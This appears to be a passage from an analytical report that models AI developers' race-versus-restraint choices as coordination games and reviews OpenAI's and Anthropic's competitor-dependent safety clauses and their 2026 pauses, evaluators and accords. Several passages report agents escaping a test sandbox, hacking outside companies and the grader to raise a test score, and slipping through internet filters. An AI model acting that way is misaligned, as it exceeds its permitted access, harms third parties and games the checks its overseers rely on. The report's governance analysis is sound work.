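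A warning that the rival does believe can speed the rival up, because proof that a system has a dangerous capability is also proof that the lab has built such a system. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines a rival that can respond to a warning by bringing forward its next investment. If a lab warns others only to reduce its own risk from a shared accident, its warnings lower the total risk even though they may speed up the rival, because the lab would keep quiet if they didn't. Outside rewards for reporting can change this result by leading a lab to publish warnings that do more to speed up its rival than to prevent accidents. A subsidy for warnings reduces the risk of accidents only if the lab itself has little to lose from an accident, and even then the best subsidy is limited. Adding a narrower, confidential channel for warnings can greatly reduce how often they speed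 up the rival.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would have little effect on a winner-takes-all race unless it led to new liability rules or other changes in the payoffs. Players would believe that the danger was greater, but they would still lose nearly everything by coming second. This prediction depends heavily on the winner taking almost everything. In the developers' game, by contrast, bad news about accidents could raise θ and so make safeguards more attractive.

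### Two countries and a shared cost

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of the two will develop AGI first. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c when AGI arrives.

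By accelerating, a country improves its expected prize by

G = (0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second).

This gain is the same whatever the rival does. If G is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If G is smaller than c, it is an equilibrium for both to keep to the baseline, and also for both to accelerate.

Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 0.25, so that G is 2. With c at 3, a country's payoffs are:

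| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

A country does best to keep to the baseline if it is at least two thirds sure that its rival will do the same. In general, this threshold is G/c. If c were 1 instead, accelerating would be better by 1 against a rival that keeps to the baseline and by 2 against one that accelerates.

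Repeated decisions can make restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose c is 1, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn the same in the meantime whatever they do. If each responds to the other's acceleration by accelerating for good, a country that accelerates first can exploit its rival for only one round. It gains 10 percent of 2, or 0.2, but brings on the shared loss of 1. So neither country wants to accelerate first, as long as each can see what the other does. If accelerating also earned a country much more in the meantime, perhaps because its companies were selling better AI, the threat of retaliation might not deter it.

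Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. They also call for verification, since a country will want to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. Their model cannot show what happens without common knowledge, because it assumes that both countries have the same information and view of the risks. They list private information as a subject for future work.

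That assumption separates their model from a global game. In a global game, each country would have a slightly inaccurate private estimate of c. No such version appears to have been published, but its result can be worked out with G still at 2. A country that believes c is below 2 accelerates whatever its rival does, and the usual elimination argument extends this to higher values of c. As the errors shrink, both countries accelerate whenever c is below 4, the value at which a country needs to be only 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back. For values of c between 2 and 4, restraint is therefore possible if c is common knowledge, but not if each country has only a private estimate. This supports RAND's emphasis on common knowledge, although both countries could still accelerate even with common knowledge.

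Above 4, private doubt does not settle the outcome. A country whose rival accelerates will suffer c whatever it does, so accelerating is its best reply however large c is, and no value of c is high enough for elimination from above to begin. The theory therefore would not rule out a race even if both countries thought a catastrophe almost certain.

This result would change if the danger were greater when both countries accelerated than when only one did, a possibility RAND's report mentions. If two accelerating countries caused an expected cost of 1.5c instead of c, a country could save 0.5c by holding back even against a reckless rival, so keeping to the baseline would be dominant for any c above 4. Elimination could then start from both ends, and with small private errors the countries would keep to the baseline whenever c was above about 2.7. Whether private doubt can lead to restraint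 in this model therefore depends on how much danger a second careless developer adds to the first.

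## Safety clauses that depend on competitors, 2025 to 2026

At least two leading developers have safety policies that depend on their rivals' behaviour. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic promises to hold back for safety's sake only when it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or well behind. The two companies therefore have opposite defaults when they know little about a rival.

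### What the companies have promised

OpenAI adopted its present clause in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another developer releases, without comparable safeguards, a system with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two danger levels) in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

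Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it does not invoke the clause. Before a release, a group of senior staff judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The clause's conditions do not apply to this judgement, though OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, has no competitor clause. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, so relaxing a requirement in the Preparedness Framework would not release the company from that commitment.

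OpenAI may not keep the clause. In August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. The announcement does not mention the clause. On 1 September OpenAI still assessed Astra against the existing framework, according to its *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices.

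Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not. An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic commits to do more, depending on its competitors' positions. The table shows these situations as of the 8 July 2026 version.

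| Situation | Evidence required | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
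| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the overall pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that AI would not meet this test merely by keeping progress steady while other sources of progress ran out. The two promises of delay therefore do not apply until such a model exists or is close, which may be soon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

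The table omits the situation most like the developers' game, in which rivals are close behind and their safeguards are poor or unknown. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation. It says that it would strongly consider pausing, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

### The clauses as threshold strategies

In the developers' game, a developer does best to keep its safeguards if it believes the probability that its rival will do the same is at least 1 − θ, which is 60 percent when θ = 0.4. Each clause can be read as a threshold strategy with its own threshold in place of 1 − θ. Neither company describes its clause this way or assigns a probability to its evidence, and there appears to be no published analysis of this kind, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

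If "rigorously confirm" means being at least 95 percent sure that the rival has dropped its safeguards, a developer with OpenAI's clause keeps its own safeguards unless it puts the chance that the rival is careful at 5 percent or less. If "strong evidence" means being at least 90 percent sure that the rival is careful, a developer with Anthropic's clause promises restraint only when it is at least that sure.

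The difference matters most when the evidence is mixed or limited. Suppose a developer initially sees a 50 percent chance that its rival is careful, then reads reports from independent inspectors. An inspector approves a careful company 90 percent of the time and a careless one 30 percent of the time. When θ is 0.4, the average gain from keeping equals the probability that the rival keeps, minus 0.6.

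| Inspectors' reports | Chance that the rival keeps | Average gain from keeping | Clause like OpenAI's | Clause like Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unfavourable | 2% | −0.58 | May relax | No promise |
| One unfavourable | 12.5% | −0.475 | Keep | No promise |
| None | 50% | −0.1 | Keep | No promise |
| One favourable | 75% | 0.15 | Keep | No promise |
| Two favourable | 90% | 0.3 | Keep | Keep |

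In two rows of the table, a developer with OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards even though it would expect to lose by doing so. This makes the clause valuable to a rival that believes the developer will follow it. But a rival that knows θ is 0.4 may doubt whether the company would accept an expected loss of 0.475 when it could rewrite its own policy. Following the clause would be in the company's interest at every level of evidence only if θ were at least 0.95.

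Anthropic's clause has the opposite weakness. After one favourable report, the developer would gain by keeping its safeguards but has not promised to keep them. Its rival then has to rely on the developer's judgement of its own interests, as it would without the clause. The 90 percent standard would match the payoffs exactly only at θ = 0.1, where a developer gains so little from joint restraint that it needs to be nearly certain its rival will hold back too.

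If neither developer has any news of the other, two with OpenAI's clause both keep their safeguards, while two with Anthropic's clause have promised nothing. One company of each kind may be enough for restraint, because the company that keeps its safeguards by default can give the other the evidence it is waiting for. Even two companies with Anthropic's clause need not wait for each other forever, since each looks at whether its competitors can show that risk is contained, which they can do before anyone delays.

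Real safeguards also come in degrees, so OpenAI's clause is less drastic than the two-action game suggests. A company that uses it must keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. If every developer had the same clause and obeyed it, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, but every other company would still have stronger safeguards than the company that made the release.

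Anthropic's promise to wait when it is ahead fits the payoffs more easily. A developer that nobody can soon overtake does not fall behind by being careful, so the penalty of 1 for keeping alone disappears and restraint is the better choice whenever θ is positive. The promise is hard to apply, however, because Anthropic would need to know about models that its rivals have not released. A rival that wanted Anthropic to wait would have to show convincingly that it was far behind, and few companies would want their investors to see that.

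### Doubts about how a rival reads the evidence

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its listed situations applies, and will then have to use its best judgement. It also acknowledges that companies may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. A rival must therefore guess what information Anthropic has and how Anthropic interprets it.

Suppose developer A has Anthropic's clause, and B has published good evidence that its own safeguards work. B thinks there is an even chance that A will find this evidence strong enough and keep its safeguards. With θ at 0.4, B needs to be at least 60 percent sure that A will keep them, so it must also believe there is at least a 20 percent chance that A would do so even if unconvinced. Anthropic's statements that it might pause in other cases could give B that much confidence. If B doubts those statements,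 it drops its safeguards, and its published evidence no longer holds. A's uncertainty about B has then led B to do what A feared, although both companies were willing to keep their safeguards.

The problem grows when both developers have such a clause. Suppose both score the same evidence about the industry's safety from 0 to 100, each with an independent error of up to 5 points. Each has promised to keep its safeguards if its score is 70 or more. Neither had any idea beforehand what the score would be, and both know that θ is 0.4.

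A developer with a score of exactly 70 thinks its rival's score is as likely to be below 70 as above it. It is therefore only 50 percent sure that its rival has reached 70, and it needs to be 60 percent sure, so it would rather drop. To be 60 percent sure, it needs a score of about 71. But if the rival also waits for 71, the developer needs 72, and so on until hardly any score is high enough. A vague standard that each company applies privately has the same problem as the e-mail game.

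At θ = 0.6, the same reasoning favours restraint. A developer needs only 40 percent confidence, so it would already want to keep its safeguards at a score of 69. Its rival can work this out and would then want to keep its own at 68. Anthropic's clause permits this because it requires the company to be careful in certain cases without forbidding it to be careful in others.

Two changes could stop the standard from rising at θ = 0.4. Each developer could bind itself firmly enough to act at 70 even when it would rather not. Alternatively, both could use a single published score, so that neither has to guess what the other has concluded. Restraint would then be possible, though both could still drop their safeguards if each expected the other to ignore the score.

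Anthropic favours something like a published score. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is adequate. It also commits to at least one outside review whenever it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model. A rival could then read an independent opinion at about the time the promises of delay took effect.

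OpenAI's duty to announce any relaxation has a similar use. Until OpenAI makes an announcement, every rival can infer that it has not used its clause, and can assume that other rivals infer the same. But OpenAI can also consider other companies' risks in ordinary release decisions, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that a careless rival has had no influence. An announcement could do harm, because the whole industry would learn at once that one company had released a dangerous system carelessly and that OpenAI had responded. Developers that might have overlooked the release would then have to consider how everyone else would react to the news.

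### Evidence about every competitor

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about "all competitors" that have a highly capable model or soon will. If a single careless company can spoil restraint for the rest, the global-game threshold is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of companies including Anthropic. The threshold is 0.5 when Anthropic has one competitor and 0.8 when it has four. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic does not derive its wording from a global-game model.

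Anthropic counts only companies at or near the highest level of capability, which keeps n small at first. But each company that reaches that level raises the threshold, so companies that reach it later matter as much as those already in the lead.

The evidence also becomes harder to collect as the number of competitors grows. If Anthropic were 90 percent sure of each competitor separately, and its doubts about them were unrelated, it would be 81 percent sure of two together and only 66 percent sure of four. To be 90 percent sure of all four, it would need to be more than 97 percent sure of each. A competitor that takes good care but publishes little about it prevents the promise from taking effect, just as a reckless one does.

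A common standard would help by linking Anthropic's doubts about its four competitors. If all four had to satisfy the same competent regulator, confidence in that regulator would give Anthropic confidence in all of them. Security could also become cheaper. Anthropic notes in its industry recommendations that companies under a credible shared safety regime would not need to guard against one another stealing their models. Each developer's restraint would then make restraint easier for the others.

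Anthropic could instead have asked for evidence about most of its competitors. Requiring only three companies out of four to be careful would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. Whether that would be wise depends on how much harm the fourth company could do. Anthropic's argument that the least careful developers would set the pace is a reason to require evidence about all of them.

OpenAI's clause also depends on the least careful company, since a single release without comparable safeguards could allow OpenAI to invoke it. If each of four rivals independently had a 5 percent chance of making such a release, the chance of at least one would be about 19 percent. More competitors therefore make an adjustment more likely, but OpenAI would still have to confirm the release and meet its other conditions first.

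### Which game are the developers in?

These clauses can make a difference only if the developers are in or near the stag hunt range. Above that range, a company would be careful without any assurance about its rivals, while below it, a company would prefer to break a promise to match careful rivals.

Racing alone does not show which game companies are in. Two developers at θ = 0.4 may both drop their safeguards because each doubts the other will show restraint, and to an outsider they would look just like two developers in a prisoner's dilemma. To tell the games apart, an observer needs to know what a company would do if it were sure its rivals would show restraint.

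If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said at Davos about pausing together, their companies are in a stag hunt. But Aumann's objection to promises applies here too, because a company that planned to exploit careful rivals might have said the same thing.

Anthropic's explanation of its February change cites a "collective action problem", which could describe either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since pausing alone is costly in both. The explanation does not address whether a company would be tempted to race even against careful rivals, which would distinguish the two games. The promise to match careful competitors is better evidence on this question, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have little reason to want it enforced. However, the promise is voluntary, and the policy containing it had just replaced a stricter one.

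In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Such common knowledge would help directly in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it could only build support for changing the payoffs.

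There is also support for the view that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation that way. RAND's model of two countries, if applied to companies, implies that a company that expects the winner to take nearly everything and thinks a disaster unlikely would race even if every rival had credibly stopped.

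Katja Grace doubts the arms race comparison. If she is right, a developer gives up little by slowing down, and coordination may be fairly easy. The disagreement is about the size of the prize and the danger, which rival companies may estimate differently. A developer that agrees with Grace would still have to consider whether its competitors do.

Some evidence comes from companies that were careful without waiting for others. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI slowed its training and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Racing was evidently not always its best choice. But the breach was recent and embarrassing, which gave OpenAI unusually strong reasons for caution for a few weeks, whatever its rivals were doing.

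A developer may also benefit from being the only careful one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. He calls this a race to the top and considers it a powerful counterweight to commercial pressure, though he is describing his own company's strategy. If being the only careful developer brought a company an extra 0.3 in recruits and customers, this would have the same effect in the global game as a government promise to cover 0.3 of its loss, and both developers would keep their safeguards at θ = 0.4. The effect is probably strongest for practices that outsiders can see and that do not slow a company much.

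A company may therefore face different games over different safeguards. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not others did, which suggests that θ is above 1 for that measure. He wants companies to coordinate on limits to the pace of progress, as they would in a stag hunt. But he considers a complete halt undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and because he believes companies can build it safely. Those reasons would hold even if every rival stopped, so his θ for a halt appears to be negative.

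Policymakers who are unsure which game applies can prepare for both. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing development through both collective action among the leading companies and government measures that change their incentives. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging", so they may need a government's help even in a stag hunt.

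## Autumn 2026: evaluators, pauses and published measures as signals to rivals

A safety policy that depends on what competitors do requires good evidence about them. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes this as a market leader offering to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors do too. OpenAI argued instead that week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Over the next six months both companies disclosed a good deal about their accidents, pauses and plans, which each could use to judge whether to hold back.

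### What the companies revealed

According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Amodei later wrote that the agents had also tried to hack the system that graded them, and that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

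OpenAI's notice of 18 August covered this incident and the possibility that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) offered on OpenAI's behalf to start building shared industry standards at once, with or without government support, including standards for when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

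Amodei's first essay followed within days. In it, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and then all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's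 *Managing frontier AI risk*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training resumed under tighter controls and without internet access.

During that pause, on 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, signed by six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set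 no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The evaluators had meanwhile started work. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR also reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

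On 22 November OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Both companies published proposals on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving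 capabilities.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first limit or what counts as passing.

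### Danger, conduct and commitment

In the developers' game, developers revise their estimates of θ when they get news about danger, and their estimates of the probability that a rival keeps to restraint when they get news about its conduct. A company's commitment changes that probability only if others expect the company to honour it. No published work appears to sort the autumn's disclosures this way or to analyse them as a global game, so the table and calculations that follow are only illustrative.

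| Disclosure | Mainly news about | Who can check it | Delays and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Danger | The companies attacked, and METR | METR's investigation appeared five weeks after the disclosure |
| OpenAI's September pause | Conduct | OpenAI's staff | The pause ended before OpenAI announced its embedded assessors |
| Evaluators' reports | Conduct and danger | Evaluators with inside access | Both companies can redact, and OpenAI can ask for delays |
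| Pretraining loss | Conduct (the pace of progress) | Outsiders can analyse the figures but not reproduce them | OpenAI measured the loss on its own code |
| Anthropic's training delay | Conduct | Anthropic's staff, and METR if its access extends to training plans | Announced after the delay had begun |
| White House accord and Paris Call | Commitment | Auditors and outside testers | Voluntary; the Paris Call has no deadlines |

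OpenAI's call for shared standards is not in the table because it is a proposal, and OpenAI did not promise to stop at any particular limit.

Every rival could read these announcements and assume the others had too, which makes them public signals. The evidence behind them is often private. For example, METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and may learn things about each that the other doesn't know. A joint public statement that both were careful would encourage restraint more than privately giving each the same assurance.

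Some proposed disclosures would not be public. Lehane wants developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose protected systems their models have broken into. That would help the victims, but rivals would learn nothing unless someone published the notice.

### A finding that lowers θ from 0.6 to 0.4

Suppose an evaluator whom both developers trust reports that AI agents can evade the industry's safeguards more easily than anyone had thought. This means the safeguards prevent fewer accidents for the same cost than people believed, so the public estimate of θ falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.2. Each developer also has a private signal with a standard error of 0.1, and both signals happen to be 0.5.

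The public estimate has a weight of one fifth in each developer's own estimate of θ, so the finding lowers each developer's estimate only from 0.52 to 0.48. The confidence a developer needs in its rival is one minus that estimate, so it rises from 48 to 52 percent. If nothing else changed, both would easily keep their safeguards.

But the finding also changes what each developer expects the other to do. Under Morris and Shin's solution for public forecasts, a developer keeps if its private signal is above 0.19 when the public estimate is 0.6. Each expects its rival's signal to be about 0.52, give or take 0.13, so it is 99 percent sure that the rival will keep. When the public estimate is 0.4, a developer needs a private signal above 0.81 to keep. Each expects its rival's signal to be about 0.48, so the chance that the rival keeps is below 1 percent. Both therefore drop, and if θ is in fact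 0.5, each gets 0 instead of 1.5.

Now suppose the evaluator tells each developer the same thing in confidence, and each believes the other has not heard. Both again lower their estimates to 0.48, but each expects its rival to still rely on the old figure and keep at any signal above 0.19. Each is therefore more than 98 percent sure that its rival will keep, so both keep. The finding undermines restraint only when each developer knows that the other has seen it. But this is a poor argument for secrecy, because restraint now depends on two mistaken beliefs that a single leak could correct.

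The effect of the public version depends on its accuracy:

| Standard error of the public estimate | Private signal needed at 0.6 | Private signal needed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | Either outcome possible | Either outcome possible |

A vague finding changes the choices of only the few developers whose private signals lie between 0.48 and 0.52, while a fairly accurate one changes nearly everyone's. With a very accurate finding, both outcomes are possible before and after, so it no longer forces the developers to drop their safeguards. But a pessimistic headline could still be the cue for both to do so.

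The same figures apply in reverse when good news about safeguards raises the public estimate from 0.4 to 0.6. The Hugging Face incident may have had this effect, because it showed that poorly contained agents can attack other companies and embarrass their developer, which makes careful containment more valuable. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. But the incident also showed what OpenAI's agents could do, and a rival might have concluded that falling behind would be worse than it had thought.

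A regulator that expected a discouraging finding could change the payoffs at the same time. In the example, a fine of 0.25 for dropping safeguards while the rival kept them would lower the threshold for a developer's own estimate from 0.73 to about 0.16. Both developers, with estimates of 0.48, would then keep their safeguards, as long as they did not take the fine itself as bad news.

### What a pause tells a rival

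At θ = 0.4, a developer must be 60 percent sure that its rival will keep its safeguards. Suppose it starts at 50 percent and then sees the rival pause. How much it learns from the pause depends on how likely a careless company would have been to pause in the same position.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If a careful company would pause after an embarrassing breach 95 percent of the time and a careless one 80 percent, a pause raises the observer's confidence that the company is careful only to 54 percent. If a careful company would delay training without a breach half the time and a careless one a tenth of the time, a delay raises that confidence to 83 percent. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, whereas Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so on these invented numbers Anthropic's delay is much better evidence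 of restraint.

That assumes the delay is real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on a forum, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a public deception. If careless companies passed off ordinary gaps in their schedules as safety measures, and so announced such delays 40 percent of the time, the observer's confidence would reach only 56 percent, too low for restraint at θ = 0.4. An evaluator with access to the original training schedule could settle the question.

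Estimates of the delay's effect also differ. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both may be right, since a delay can shrink a company's lead while barely slowing the industry. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay ruinous, though one day's trading is weak evidence. The transfer of more than 100 staff may be a better signal than the delay, because losing them would hurt a company intent on racing, and they would know if the transfer was a sham.

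Evidence of conduct also has to arrive in time. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, so if an evaluator's report had taken a month to clear redactions, rivals would have learned of the pause from it only after the pause had ended. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory, so rivals know when to check again. But Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* that faster reporting is not always enough when trust is very low.

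Rivals learn less from the accord and the Paris Call, because a company that promises testing "where appropriate" can still decide that testing is inappropriate. Aumann's objection to promises also applies, though audits could overcome it if rivals saw the results.

OpenAI's proposed limits could do more, because with a shared limit each company knows when the others must stop and prove their safeguards. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which expresses the same information as pretraining loss, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. The companies would need to measure perplexity on the same text, since a score on OpenAI's own code is hard to compare with a rival's score on something else. They would also need a common judge, because if each company applied the standard privately, it could unravel at θ = 0.4, as in the earlier example of scores out of 100.

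### Objections to openness

Openness can reveal a company's lead to its rivals. In its August notice, OpenAI warned rivals about a danger but also told them that Astra might be exceptionally capable. METR's finding about Anthropic's pace and OpenAI's loss record could likewise lead a company to believe that it was falling behind and had to hurry. Secrecy carries a similar risk, because a company can build up a lead unseen. A partial solution is to publish information about conduct and keep technical details confidential. Evaluators could report that a company had kept to its pause, or that its safeguards had passed a test, without describing what the model could do. As in the earlier pass-fail example, such a verdict can encourage restraint more than a precise score would, provided the evaluator commits to the pass mark beforehand.

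A company may also disclose only what suits it. In the earlier example of inspectors, one favourable report raised a rival's confidence from 50 to 75 percent. If redactions made half of all unfavourable reports look favourable, the same report would raise it to only 59 percent, just short of the 60 needed at θ = 0.4. The rival would discount the report even if the company had removed nothing, because it could not tell whether anything was missing.

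Embedded evaluators are the main answer to this because they write their own reports. The rules for redacting those reports matter as much as the evaluators' access. A rule that covers only security details and trade secrets leaves a rival less uncertain about what is missing than a general right to remove confidential material. Evaluators could also say how much they had removed and whether it would have changed their conclusion. Fixed reporting dates would also help by preventing a company from delaying bad news until a convenient moment.

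The third objection is legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a joint pause looks like such an agreement, and that safety may be no defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Act. Even a company that eventually won could face years of litigation under threat of triple damages.

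Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defection that make a pause effective would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. The global-game analysis leads to the same difficulty, because the assurances that let developers rely on one another are the ones an antitrust lawyer would advise them not to exchange.

A company that pauses on its own takes little legal risk, because there is no agreement. Felstead doubts that a lone pause would achieve much, and Anthropic likewise argued in June that it would only change which company was in front. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, one firm's stop can lead a rational rival to stop too. With enough trust and fast enough detection, public pauses might therefore achieve some coordination without a contract.

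Separate contracts with a common auditor are a middle course. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and all resume once they meet agreed safety conditions. The scheme would be easier to defend if each company contracted only with the auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. METR's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI resemble this in form, although its announced role is to assess and report. Felstead would also like the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. A statute requiring companies to stop at certain capability levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies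 do not conspire by obeying the law.

### Who should set the pace?

Some critics think the companies should not be making these decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn far less than the staff beside them to eventually apply for jobs at the company, and thinks the arrangement looks more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

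Karpf wrote before Anthropic published the evaluators' terms, which give the company no veto over METR's reports. That answers part of the objection, but the arrangement is voluntary and lasts only as long as Anthropic is willing to continue it. Even if the suspicion is wrong, a rival that thinks METR has become too close to Anthropic will not rely on a favourable report, however accurate, and will expect other rivals to distrust the report too.

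The White House accord is open to the same criticism. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

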